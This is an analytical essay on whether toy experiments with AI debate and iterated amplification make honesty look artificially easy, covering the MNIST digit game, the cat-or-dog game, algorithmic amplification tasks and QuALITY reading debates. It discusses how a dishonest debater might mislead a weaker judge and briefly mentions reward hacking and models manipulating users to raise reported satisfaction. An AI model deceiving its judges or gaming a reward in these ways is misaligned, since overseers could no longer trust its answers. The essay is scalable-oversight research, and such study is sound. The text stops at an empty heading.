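# Why toy debate and amplification experiments may make honesty artificially easy

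## What are debate and amplification, and when would honesty be artificially easy?

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge who is weaker than either of them, and each earns a reward for winning. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, the AI system answers those, the person combines the answers, and the system learns from the result. Both methods are approaches to scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs.

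Developers train models by scoring their outputs, so the training is only as good as the scoring. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, rank tasks by how much a human scorer can do. A person can classify an image, so a model can learn to do it from human examples. A person may be unable to steer an oddly built robot through a backflip but can judge one, so a model can learn from human preferences. For harder tasks, a person can neither produce the right answer nor recognise it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call these tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Developers could score an economic policy by waiting some years to see how the economy fared, but a model would learn very slowly that way. They therefore tend to use a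 proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a model strongly optimised to raise reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users.

### The debate game

In its simplest version the game of Irving and colleagues has five parts:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
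4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent maximises its own chance of winning.

A model plays many such games, usually against a copy of itself, and the judge's verdicts serve as its reward. After training, the debate is no longer needed, so the user can ask a question and stop after the second step.

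Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, one can hope that at equilibrium, where neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. A debate experiment therefore tests the claim in one setting, and the result applies to other settings only to the extent that they resemble it.

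Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch her answer to Hawaii during the exchange, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska and switching concedes defeat. Now suppose that Bob made up the expedited service. Alice can deny it in one sentence, but Bob must then invent more details that fit everything else the judge knows. The central claim is a conjecture that Bob's task is harder.

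The judge in this story never hears about beaches or average temperatures. A full justification would be a tree of every point and counterpoint. A debate follows a single path through that tree, and the path is evidence about the whole tree only if both agents choose their moves well. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, similarly told the interviewer Daniel Filan that a transcript supports the winning side's answer only if we assume the opponent raised the relevant criticisms. A weak opponent therefore makes a test of debate unreliable even when the judge reaches the right verdict.

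The argument also has a mathematical version. Suppose a judge *H* can run any computation whose length grows as a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Alone, the judge can settle only questions it can compute directly. If Alice offers a statement *x* and Bob a reply *y*, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that Alice has a statement that *H* accepts whatever Bob replies. Irving and colleagues prove that with enough turns and optimal play, such a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but no comparable limit on time. They use counting primes as an example. Alice states how many primes there are in a huge range and how many are in its lower half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob names that half. They continue halving until a single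 number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is limited but never makes mistakes. Real debaters have limits, and an honest one may know that an opponent's long argument contains an error without being able to find it. This is called the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### Iterated amplification

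Barnes used the vacation question for amplification as well. Here the supervisor asks the model several smaller questions, about the climate the traveller likes, the price of flights and the state of the passport, and then makes the decision. Christiano and colleagues write *H* for the human supervisor, *X* for the model and Amplify*ᴴ*(*X*) for the two working together. One cycle runs as follows:

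1. *H* receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help.
2. *X* answers the subquestion. *H* asks another in the light of that answer, up to a fixed number.
3. *H* combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. *X* learns, by supervised learning, to give that combined answer when it sees the original question alone.
5. The cycle starts again with the improved *X*.

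Because human time is expensive, a second model learns to imitate *H*'s choices and produces most of the training data. At first *X* answers at random, so *H* can answer only the questions that need no help. *X* learns to copy those answers and becomes slightly useful. *H* can then use its help to answer slightly harder questions, and *X* learns to copy those answers too. If all goes well, the final model approximates what a very large team of copies of *H* would have answered, without having to work through the subquestions.

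Amplification uses no external measure of success. It assumes that a person coordinating several copies of *X* does better than one copy alone, and Christiano and colleagues note that a small improvement is enough, since the next cycle builds on it. It also needs an assumption about lying, because if *X* gives a false subanswer that *H* cannot recognise as false, *H*'s only protection is to ask further questions until the answers contradict each other. According to Irving and colleagues, debate assumes that lying is harder than arguing against a lie before a human judge, while amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie when a human both asks the questions and judges the answers.

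Basic amplification requires more of the human than debate does, because a person has to think of the question that would expose a flaw, whereas in debate a strong AI system looks for the flaw. Irving and colleagues observe that this difference disappears if developers train a second AI system to ask those questions. In the 2018 amplification experiments, a hand-written program replaced the human supervisor and supplied the right subquestions from the start.

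### Knowing more in place of thinking better

Nobody could run the intended test in 2018 because it requires AI systems that surpass people at a task and can argue about it in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues judged the dialogue models of the time to be far from human performance, so they used images instead. Only the debaters saw the picture, and the rules limited how much they could reveal to the judge. Irving and colleagues wrote, "we replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'." Christiano and colleagues made a comparable choice when they used small algorithmic problems, for which a program can easily compute correct answers.

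The substitution separates two advantages that a superhuman system would have together: an information gap, where the debaters have seen something the judge has not, and a capability gap, where the debaters reason better than the judge about the same material. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) mainly tested an information gap. Its debaters argued about a science-fiction story that the judge could not read, and in some experiments the judge was as capable a model as the debaters. Barnes came closer to a capability gap by having people who knew a lot of physics debate physics problems before judges who knew little.

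An information gap can favour debate in a way that a capability gap does not. A judge who hasn't seen the story has to rely on the debaters, and a single quotation may be enough to answer the question. More quotations may not help a judge who has all the material but cannot follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues also tested a capability gap, with GPT-4 debating before the weaker model Claude 2, and Claude 2 did no better than when it answered the questions alone. They suspected that the judge was too poor at weighing arguments, and noted that a judge with its own knowledge can disregard the debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found a similar pattern across nine tasks. Debate beat the unaided judge when only the debaters could see the article, and gave a small advantage or none on the other tasks.

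These are results for the models of 2023 and 2024. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid no text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments before non-experts, whose share of correct judgments rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. The gap between debater and judge is still not purely one of reasoning, since a model that remembers the history of supersonic aircraft also knows more than a person who does not.

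### Measuring an advantage for honesty

Researchers describe three different outcomes as honesty winning. Two of these are the honest win rate, which is the share of debates won by the debater defending the correct answer, and judge accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. The two figures are equal when the experimenter assigns one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge must choose between them. They can differ when debaters choose their own answers, because both may choose the same wrong one.

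Policy accuracy is the share of questions that the trained model itself answers correctly, regardless of the judge's verdict. A model's reward can keep rising while its policy accuracy falls. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* when they trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as a judge that saw only the solution, with no opponent to criticise it. Judge accuracy can also mislead. If a model is right three times in four, a judge who approves every solution scores 75% without detecting any errors.

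Each of these figures also needs a baseline for comparison. One is the judge answering unaided. The other common one is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues (2023) established this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In the usual design, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) considered consultancy a weak baseline for that reason. They added open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and found that the judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong.

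*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) shows how much the measured benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with ordinary consultancy. When the judge read two consultants together, one for each side, and neither had seen the other's case, accuracy was 75%. Most of the nine-point gain from debate therefore came from hearing both sides, and refutation, on which the central claim depends, can account for at most two points.

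With this in place, inflation has a simple definition. Let *A* be the measured advantage for honesty, for instance judge accuracy in debate minus judge accuracy in a stated comparison. For a given feature of an experiment,

inflation = *A* (feature present) − *A* (feature removed).

Both terms must use the same outcome and the same comparison. Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided, so the advantage of debate is 10 points over consultancy or 28 over unaided judgment. A judge who begins at 48% also has more room to improve than one who begins above 70%, so a change of task that shifts the starting point will alter *A* even if lying has become no easier.

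Positive inflation is clearest when the liar concedes. Khan and colleagues found that models often gave up when they had to defend a falsehood, which makes the judge's choice easy. If the liar gave up every time, judge accuracy would be 100%, but we would learn nothing from the experiment about a liar who persisted.

Inflation can be negative, which means the toy feature made honesty look harder than it is. Michael and colleagues examined the debates their judges got wrong and found that in 46% of them, the honest debater could have used the evidence better. A more skilful honest debater would probably have raised the score. Some features hardly matter. Changing the number of turns, for example, had little effect in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments. An artificial feature therefore doesn't always inflate the result, and only the subtraction can establish whether it did.

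Six features of the published experiments are the most likely to have made honesty artificially easy. In the first debates, a precommitment rule made the liar name one false answer at the start and stick to it. Judges often had evidence that no debater could fake, such as true pixels from an image or quotations that software had matched against the text. Many of the dishonest debaters were models that had not been trained to win. The arguments were short, which left little room to hide an error. Some experimenters chose questions about which judges could have no prior opinion, as Khan and colleagues did with their obscure science-fiction stories. The experimenters also knew the right answers, so they could discard ambiguous questions and make sure that one debater always defended the truth.

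## What did the first toy experiments show, and what helped honesty win?

The first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, had all of these features except the weak liar, and its results show how much the precommitment rule mattered. It used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Two players take turns uncovering single pixels of a hidden digit, and after four or six pixels the judge picks the winner.

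### The digit game

The judge is a small neural network. Before any debates, Irving and colleagues trained it to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels, which lie on the white pen stroke and not on the black background. The trained judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six such pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. They did not train it further during the debates, because that would have required the right answers, which debate is meant to do without.

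Irving and colleagues made one player honest and the other a liar. If the honest player can beat any liar, they reasoned, then honesty is the best strategy, and a player trained to play optimally would end up honest. The game runs as follows:

1. Both players see the whole image.
2. The honest player argues for the true digit. In the version with precommitment, the liar names a false digit and has to keep to it.
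3. The players take turns revealing one nonzero pixel. In the six-pixel game each of them reveals three.
4. The judge gives each of the ten digits a score. With precommitment, only the scores of the two claimed digits count, and the higher one wins. Without precommitment, the liar wins if any wrong digit has the highest score of the ten.

Neither player had learned the game beforehand. Each chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in Go programs. The search tries many possible continuations and explores the promising ones further. Before each move, a player ran 10,000 of these trials, or rollouts, each ending in the judge's verdict, and then made the move it had tried most often. To find the best lie, Irving and colleagues played nine games on every image, one for each false digit, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies succeeded. The search is partly random,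 so taking the best of nine results favours the liar slightly. They reduced this effect by averaging three runs for each lie, which raised the honest win rate by 1.2 percentage points with six pixels and by 1.4 with four.

| Pixels shown | First to move | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Honest win rate, no precommitment | Honest win rate, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
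| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player did better than random pixels in every row. In a blog post about the experiment, Irving and colleagues explained this with the intuition that an image probably contains more pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. The judge can therefore learn more from six pixels, three picked by an honest player and three by a liar, than from six random ones.

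### What precommitment added

The experiment's best-known result is that, with six pixels, accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate and precommitment. Debate alone added 15.0 points, and precommitment added the other 14.5, about half of the rise. With four pixels, debate alone added 11.5 points and precommitment added 25.5, more than two thirds of the total gain.

Comparing 59.4% with 88.9% is also unfair, because precommitment reduces the number of digits that count from ten to two. Suppose the image shows a 5, the liar has claimed a 6, and after the last pixel the judge scores 3 highest, 5 second and 6 third. The honest player wins with precommitment, because 5 beats 6 and nobody argued for 3, but loses without it, because 3 beats 5. The 59.4% for random pixels comes from the stricter test, which counts the judge's preference for 3 as an error. A correct digit that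 beats all nine rivals also beats any one of them, so random pixels would score at least 59.4%, and very likely more, if the judge only had to choose between the truth and a lie fixed beforehand. The results table doesn't include that figure. The fair comparisons are therefore between random pixels and debate without precommitment, which score 59.4% and 74.4% with six pixels, and 48.2% and 59.7% with four.

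Playing without precommitment is equivalent to letting the liar name its digit after the last pixel, because it would then name whichever wrong digit had scored highest. The 14.5 and 25.5 points therefore measure how much a liar loses by having to choose early, which is the inflation due to precommitment in the sense defined earlier.

It is less clear whether precommitment counts as artificial help. Irving and colleagues regarded it as the more faithful version of debate and included the version without it only for illustration. In their vacation example, a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through has lost, and a liar in the digit game who switches from 6 to 3 should lose too. They also thought precommitment explained why a short debate can be enough. Once the liar has committed to a 6, the honest player can use all of their few pixels to show that the digit isn't a 6, rather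 than having to rule out nine digits with them.

I think the artificial part is how easily the rule can be enforced. The digit game has ten possible answers, only one of which can be true, and a line of code can hold the liar to its choice. In ordinary language, someone has to decide whether a later statement clarifies the debater's answer or changes it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, thought commitments were critical to the success of debate, and noted that designers would need rules for how each new argument changes what a debater is committed to. A liar who could evade those rules would regain some of the points that the liar in the digit game lost by having to precommit.

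The order of moves mattered much more without precommitment, which is another reason to be careful with that version. Moving second gained the honest player 17.4 points with four pixels and 14.1 with six, compared with about 3 points in either case with precommitment. Kovařík and Carey's rule of thumb, derived from their own model of debate, is that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if reversing the order of the arguments changes the result a great deal.

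### A strong liar who had only true pixels

The liar in the digit game played well. It could test its moves on the actual judge, using the image under debate, in thousands of rollouts per turn. Irving and colleagues describe this as the limit of a debater that makes no generalisation errors. The search was not exhaustive, since an image with 100 nonzero pixels allows about 94 million sequences of four moves. With two moves left, though, only 9,506 sequences remain, fewer than the number of rollouts. We therefore cannot attribute the honest player's success to a weak opponent, as we can when a language model gives up after being told to defend a falsehood.

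The liar could choose which part of the stroke to show, but it could not misreport a pixel. The blog post describes a game in which the liar tries to pass off a 5 as a 6 by tracing the bottom curve, which both digits share. The honest player responds by showing pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none. If the liar could have invented pixels, it could have drawn the missing part of the 6.

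Irving and colleagues wrote that debate only works with this guarantee that the revealed material cannot be a lie, and that two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever uncovers the coin. But they ran no version with false pixels, so the experiment does not measure how much the guarantee helped honesty win. Verified quotations served the same purpose in the later reading experiments.

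Players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which worked against honesty because the honest player could never point to an empty spot. Lies tended to succeed when the false claim was an 8 or a 9, and the judge was especially likely to mistake a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. An 8 covers much of the area that other digits cover, so the simplest way to refute a false 8 is to show black where an 8 would be white. Irving and colleagues thought the restriction probably caused these errors. They did not run the game with black pixels allowed, but if they were right, the restriction made honesty look harder than it would otherwise have been.

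Going from four pixels to six increased the advantage over random pixels from 11.5 to 15.0 points in the version without precommitment, so the honest player did not benefit from the debates being so short. Each extra pixel added a true fact about the image, and a single pixel is too simple to contain a hidden error.

True evidence does not always protect the honest side, though. Kovařík and Carey showed this with feature debate, a mathematical model based on the digit game. In the model, the world is a long list of features, both debaters know all of them, and each argument reveals the true value of one. Kovařík and Carey left out false claims about features because they reasoned that lying would not help a debater, since the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could test it. After *N* rounds, the judge has seen 2*N* features and forms an estimate. A debater does well if its answer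 is close to that estimate and the opponent's is far from it.

In a hypothetical three-round debate about whether seven switches are all on, the judge starts out thinking that each switch is as likely to be on as off. All seven are on. The honest debater reveals three of them, while the liar reveals features unrelated to the switches. Four switches remain unseen, so the judge puts the probability that all seven are on at (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, and the liar wins without saying anything false. If the question is instead whether an odd number of switches are on, even one hidden switch leaves the judge at exactly 50%.

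They prove that debate reaches the truth if the answer depends on at most *N* features, because the honest debater can then reveal all of them without help. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Honesty is much easier with digits than with switches, because many pixels carry overlapping information and no single hidden pixel turns a 5 into a 6. The judge got nearly half of the images right from just four random pixels. The honest player was therefore helped both by the guarantee that pixels were true and by a question on which a few true pixels provide a lot of information. A test that kept the guarantee but used a question like the one about the switches could have had a very different result.

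The judge's training may have helped the liar. The judge learned from pixels chosen at random, so it could not account for players with opposite aims choosing the pixels it saw in the debate. Kovařík and Carey give their model judge the same limitation. A person who knows that one side is trying to mislead might discount a suspiciously neat row of pixels, but might also discount the honest player's choices, so the net effect is uncertain.

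*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, called the digit results promising. It also raised two questions those results leave open: whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge accurately if the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### Cat or dog

A second game from 2018 let the debaters say anything, true or false. People played both debaters and the judge. The debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge had to find out which it was. The debaters could also draw rectangles, which the judge saw on a blank background, and each could reveal one pixel per game, which was always accurate. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning the sides at random, because two people who picked their own sides might both choose to be honest.

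In their example, the picture shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, marks a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the picture shows a dog, cannot admit there is an eye there, so he says it is a blade of grass and the dog is playing on a lawn. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, which Bob then has to explain. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

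Limiting each player to revealing one pixel hardly constrains the debate, because Alice can still state the colour of any pixel in words. If her statement is false, Bob can reveal that pixel and win immediately. If he doesn't, the judge can take the statement as true. The ability to reveal one pixel therefore supports every statement specific enough to be checked that way. Irving and colleagues concluded that the remaining limits were the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

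Kovařík and Carey used a similar exchange to explain how commitments would work inside an argument. One debater says that a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other says that it is the collar of a white cat. The exchange continues until one of them makes a claim that contradicts their own answer or an earlier statement, or that is specific enough for the judge to check. A liar in this game adds a commitment with almost every sentence, and each one has to agree with a real photograph, whereas a liar in the digit game commits only once, to a digit.

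Irving and colleagues played the game informally, so their results are anecdotal. They reported that lying was extremely difficult if the players knew how to play, and that the honest player usually won. They gave no numbers and left formal experiments to later work. They admitted that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

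According to the blog post, Irving and colleagues usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to construct a detailed lie. Alice only has to look at the picture, while Bob has to invent one and remember it. Some of the honest player's advantage therefore came from the extra mental effort of lying. We do not know how much of it would remain against a liar that could compose a complete and consistent false picture before the first question, as a language model might. The speed limit removed part of the advantage, but we cannot tell how much without figures for games with and without the limit.

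### Five problems with known solutions

The amplification experiments had no opponent. Christiano and colleagues chose five computational problems. In each, the model *X* receives data, such as a graph or a table of values, and answers questions about it. A hand-written program stands in for the human supervisor and breaks each question into simpler ones. The last column of the table shows how many times the experimenters consulted the program during training.

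| Task | Question | How the program breaks it up | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where does an element end up after a fixed rearrangement of 64 elements has been applied *k* times? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one of 64 variables, many of them defined in terms of others? | Look up the definition, find the two values it needs, combine them | 6,000 |
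| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the path, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0??1??? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

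The first task shows the method most clearly. Think of a fixed shuffle of 64 cards, written σ, so that σ(*x*) is the position to which the shuffle sends the card in position *x*. The question is where that card will be after *k* shuffles, written σ*ᵏ*(*x*). The program uses two rules:

σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)) when the number of shuffles is even, and

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))) when it is odd.

For 13 shuffles, which is twice 6 plus 1, the steps are these:

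1. The program asks *X* where the card in position *x* will be after 6 shuffles. *X* answers *y*.
2. The program asks *X* where the card in position *y* will be after 6 shuffles. *X* answers *z*.
3. The program looks up σ(*z*), the effect of one more shuffle, and gives that as the answer.
4. *X* trains on the pair consisting of the original question about 13 shuffles and this answer.

*X* can answer questions about 6 shuffles because it has trained on answers assembled from 3 shuffles. The program can work out 3 shuffles without *X* by looking up one shuffle three times in a row. Each training example uses only one level of the breakdown. The trained *X* may answer the question about 13 shuffles by some method quite unlike halving.

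Christiano and colleagues compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, with at worst modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. It used no correct answers to the full questions, only the thousands of breakdowns counted in the table, while supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples. The researchers hoped at best to match supervised learning. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the aim as doing so with less information, on tasks with direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know".

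This is good evidence that the training process can be stable. *X* was learning from a moving target built out of its own earlier answers, and the process might well have settled on nonsense, but it didn't. However, the experiments provide very little evidence about whether honest answers beat dishonest ones, because *X* only imitated and had no reason to give a dishonest answer. Its false subanswers were the mistakes of a half-trained model, which a supervisor can deal with more easily than falsehoods chosen to survive its questions. Without a dishonest condition, we can't measure any advantage for honesty or calculate how much the toy setup inflated it.

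Christiano and colleagues acknowledged most of this and listed four simplifications. The first was replacing the human with a program. They wrote that the experiments did not show whether people can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier breakdowns that people would produce. The second was using problems whose answers a computer can work out. This allowed a comparison with supervised learning, but the intended tasks would not have such answers.

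The third simplification was that *X* learned by imitation. They expected that in many important applications, developers would instead train *X* to maximise a reward derived from the amplified system. I think this matters most for honesty, because a model that maximises a reward gains from any answer the reward overrates, whether or not the answer is true.

Fourth, the experimenters knew how the program would proceed, so they could choose a suitable range of training questions in advance. *X* has to be trained on every kind of subquestion that the supervisor might ask, and for a real task the designer would have to work out that range.

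The tasks included two further kinds of help. Each task had some primitive questions, such as what a single shuffle does to a card or whether a link joins two points, and the program received the correct answers to these directly, without going through *X*. These answers played the same role in amplification as true pixels did in debate. The program could also use them to catch errors. In the shortest-path task, it asks *X* for the first point on the route, checks that a link leads there, and returns a question mark instead of a distance if there is no link. Subquestions about a transport policy or a security flaw can rarely be checked this way.

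Even with this help, *X* was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system needed several correct subanswers at once, so it did slightly worse on each harder level than *X* did on the level below. These losses can add up over many levels.

### Which experiment had which advantage

The table compares the three experiments. Each entry shows only that a form of help was present. Precommitment in the digit game is the only one whose effect we know the size of.

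| Possible help for honesty | Digit game | Cat-or-dog game | Five algorithmic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar tied to one answer | Yes in the main version, worth 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 with four | Yes, one side argues for a cat and the other for a dog | No liar |
| Evidence that nobody can fake | Yes, every pixel | Yes, one pixel per player; words could be false | Yes, answers to primitive questions |
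| Weak liar | No, 10,000 rollouts per move | Partly, since people find detailed lies hard to invent | No liar; the model only imitates |
| Short argument | Yes, four or six pixels, though more pixels helped the honest player | Yes, a conversation about one picture | Yes, one level of breakdown per training example |
| Judge without a prior opinion | Yes, though easily persuaded of an 8 or a 9 | Yes, nothing at stake between cat and dog | Yes, a program |
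| Supervisor that makes no mistakes | No | No | Yes, by design |
| Right answers known to the experimenter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

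## How much of the benefit comes from evidence the judge can check?

In the reading experiments, quotations served the same purpose as the true pixels in the digit game. Only the debaters read the story, and software marked each quotation that matched it word for word. Debate's best-known results come from this design. But a judge who hasn't read the story will gain from almost any true sentences about it, so the results could be good even if lying were no harder than refuting a lie.

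### What a marked quotation prevents

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. The researchers kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that all readers got right with unlimited time. They dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation could have settled them. In each round, each of the two debaters could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of marked quotation, so the judge saw at most 1.8% of an average story per round.

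The software checks quotes only by comparing strings of characters, so it doesn't detect whether a speaker in the story is joking or whether the next sentence reverses the meaning. Suppose the question is who sabotaged the ship, and the answer is the mechanic. A liar who has to blame the captain can quote the captain's words "I did it" and leave out the crew's laughter, but cannot quote a confession that isn't in the story. The honest debater can quote the laughter and the passage in which the mechanic cuts the cable. In most stories, the honest debater has better evidence to choose from.

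Lying is easier without marked quotations. Khan and colleagues pointed out that the liar could then invent a version of the story in which its answer is right, and a judge without the text could not detect this. They therefore limited their conclusions to debates with verified evidence.

A crude model shows how far true passages alone could take a judge. Let *r* be the share of debates in which a decisive passage appears. Suppose the judge always recognises such a passage, and otherwise tosses a coin between the two answers. Then

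judge accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 = (1 + *r*)/2.

In 2023, human judges reached 84% accuracy with human debaters, which corresponds to *r* = 0.68 in the model. The model's judge never weighs an argument or notices a refutation. Real judges do both, but we can't tell them apart from the model's judge by accuracy alone. A good search engine, or any other method that showed the judge the right passage in two out of three stories, would do about as well.

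### From no effect to 88%

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran the first reading debates, in which people debated QuALITY questions for one turn in one study and two turns in the next. Neither study found a significant improvement in human judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites both as evidence that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage.

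Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions, with a small penalty for each extra round. They were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies (p = 0.04). In 91% of debates, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so without help they would have done little better than chance.

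Having an opponent helped these judges, and much of the help consisted of finding the right passage. Judges did ten points worse in consultancies than in debates, even though consultancies revealed more of the story on average (5.8% versus 3.5%), so the amount of true text cannot explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to supply that evidence.

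The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which made its consultancies easy to judge. When GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer in a consultancy, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a person argued for the wrong answer.

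Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters a year later. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen drafts of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds and 900 words at most. Human judges reached the 88% accuracy already mentioned. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76%, but the same model reached 92.5% when it could read the story. Khan and colleagues measured how much of this difference debate made up:

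share recovered = (accuracy with debate − accuracy unaided) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy unaided).

Debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy that the judge lost when the experimenters withheld the story.

| Study | Length and exchange | Judge's access to the text | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | One turn, then two | Visible, according to Elasky and colleagues | Simple baselines | No significant gain |
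| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | 2.7 rounds on average with human debaters; the judge asks questions and decides when to stop | Marked quotations only | Consultancy | 84% against 74% with human debaters, 78% against 80% with GPT-4 |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Three rounds; the judge asks questions in one version | Marked quotations only | Consultancy and unaided judge | 88% against 78% and 60% with human judges |
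| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Three rounds; the judge asks nothing | Marked passages on three tasks, everything on six | Consultancy and unaided judge | Better than most unaided judges on the three tasks, mixed on the others |

The studies from 2022 to 2024 differ in so many ways that no pair of them isolates the effect of hiding the text. Length and interaction are the less likely explanations. The number of turns had little effect in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, and Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Length may matter more when both the debaters and the judges are human, since a quarter of the wrong verdicts in the 2023 debates came from judges who had stopped after one round. The more likely explanations are the hidden text, the choice of comparison and the debaters' skill.

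### Quotations did more than arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations contributed by having GPT-4-Turbo debate and judge with quotations only, arguments only, or both. Judge accuracy was highest with quotations only and lowest with arguments only. According to the researchers, a debater with the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotations, and any free text makes that debater more persuasive. They used both in the main experiments because that is more natural for human readers.

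Accuracy fell without the verified quotations, which is positive inflation as defined earlier. The size of the inflation is uncertain because the arguments-only version removed both the sentences from the story and the guarantee that they were genuine. Separating these effects would require a version in which debaters may quote the story but no software marks the quotations as genuine. Accuracy in consultancy also fell without the quotations, so debate's lead over consultancy may have shrunk much less than its lead over the unaided judge.

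The order of the three versions doesn't fit easily with the theory of debate, whose central claim concerns refutation. The judge did best when the debaters could not explain what was wrong with the other side's case. This is not decisive, because a well-chosen quotation can itself be a rebuttal. But Kenton and colleagues also noticed that extra rounds brought no gain on these questions. They suggested that a judge could answer straight after the opening statements, and that pointing out an opponent's flaws may give no advantage on this task.

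The human judges' mistakes also had more to do with evidence than with reasoning. The most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. The marking did not fully protect AI judges, which sometimes believed unmarked quotations despite being instructed not to.

### Removing the information gap

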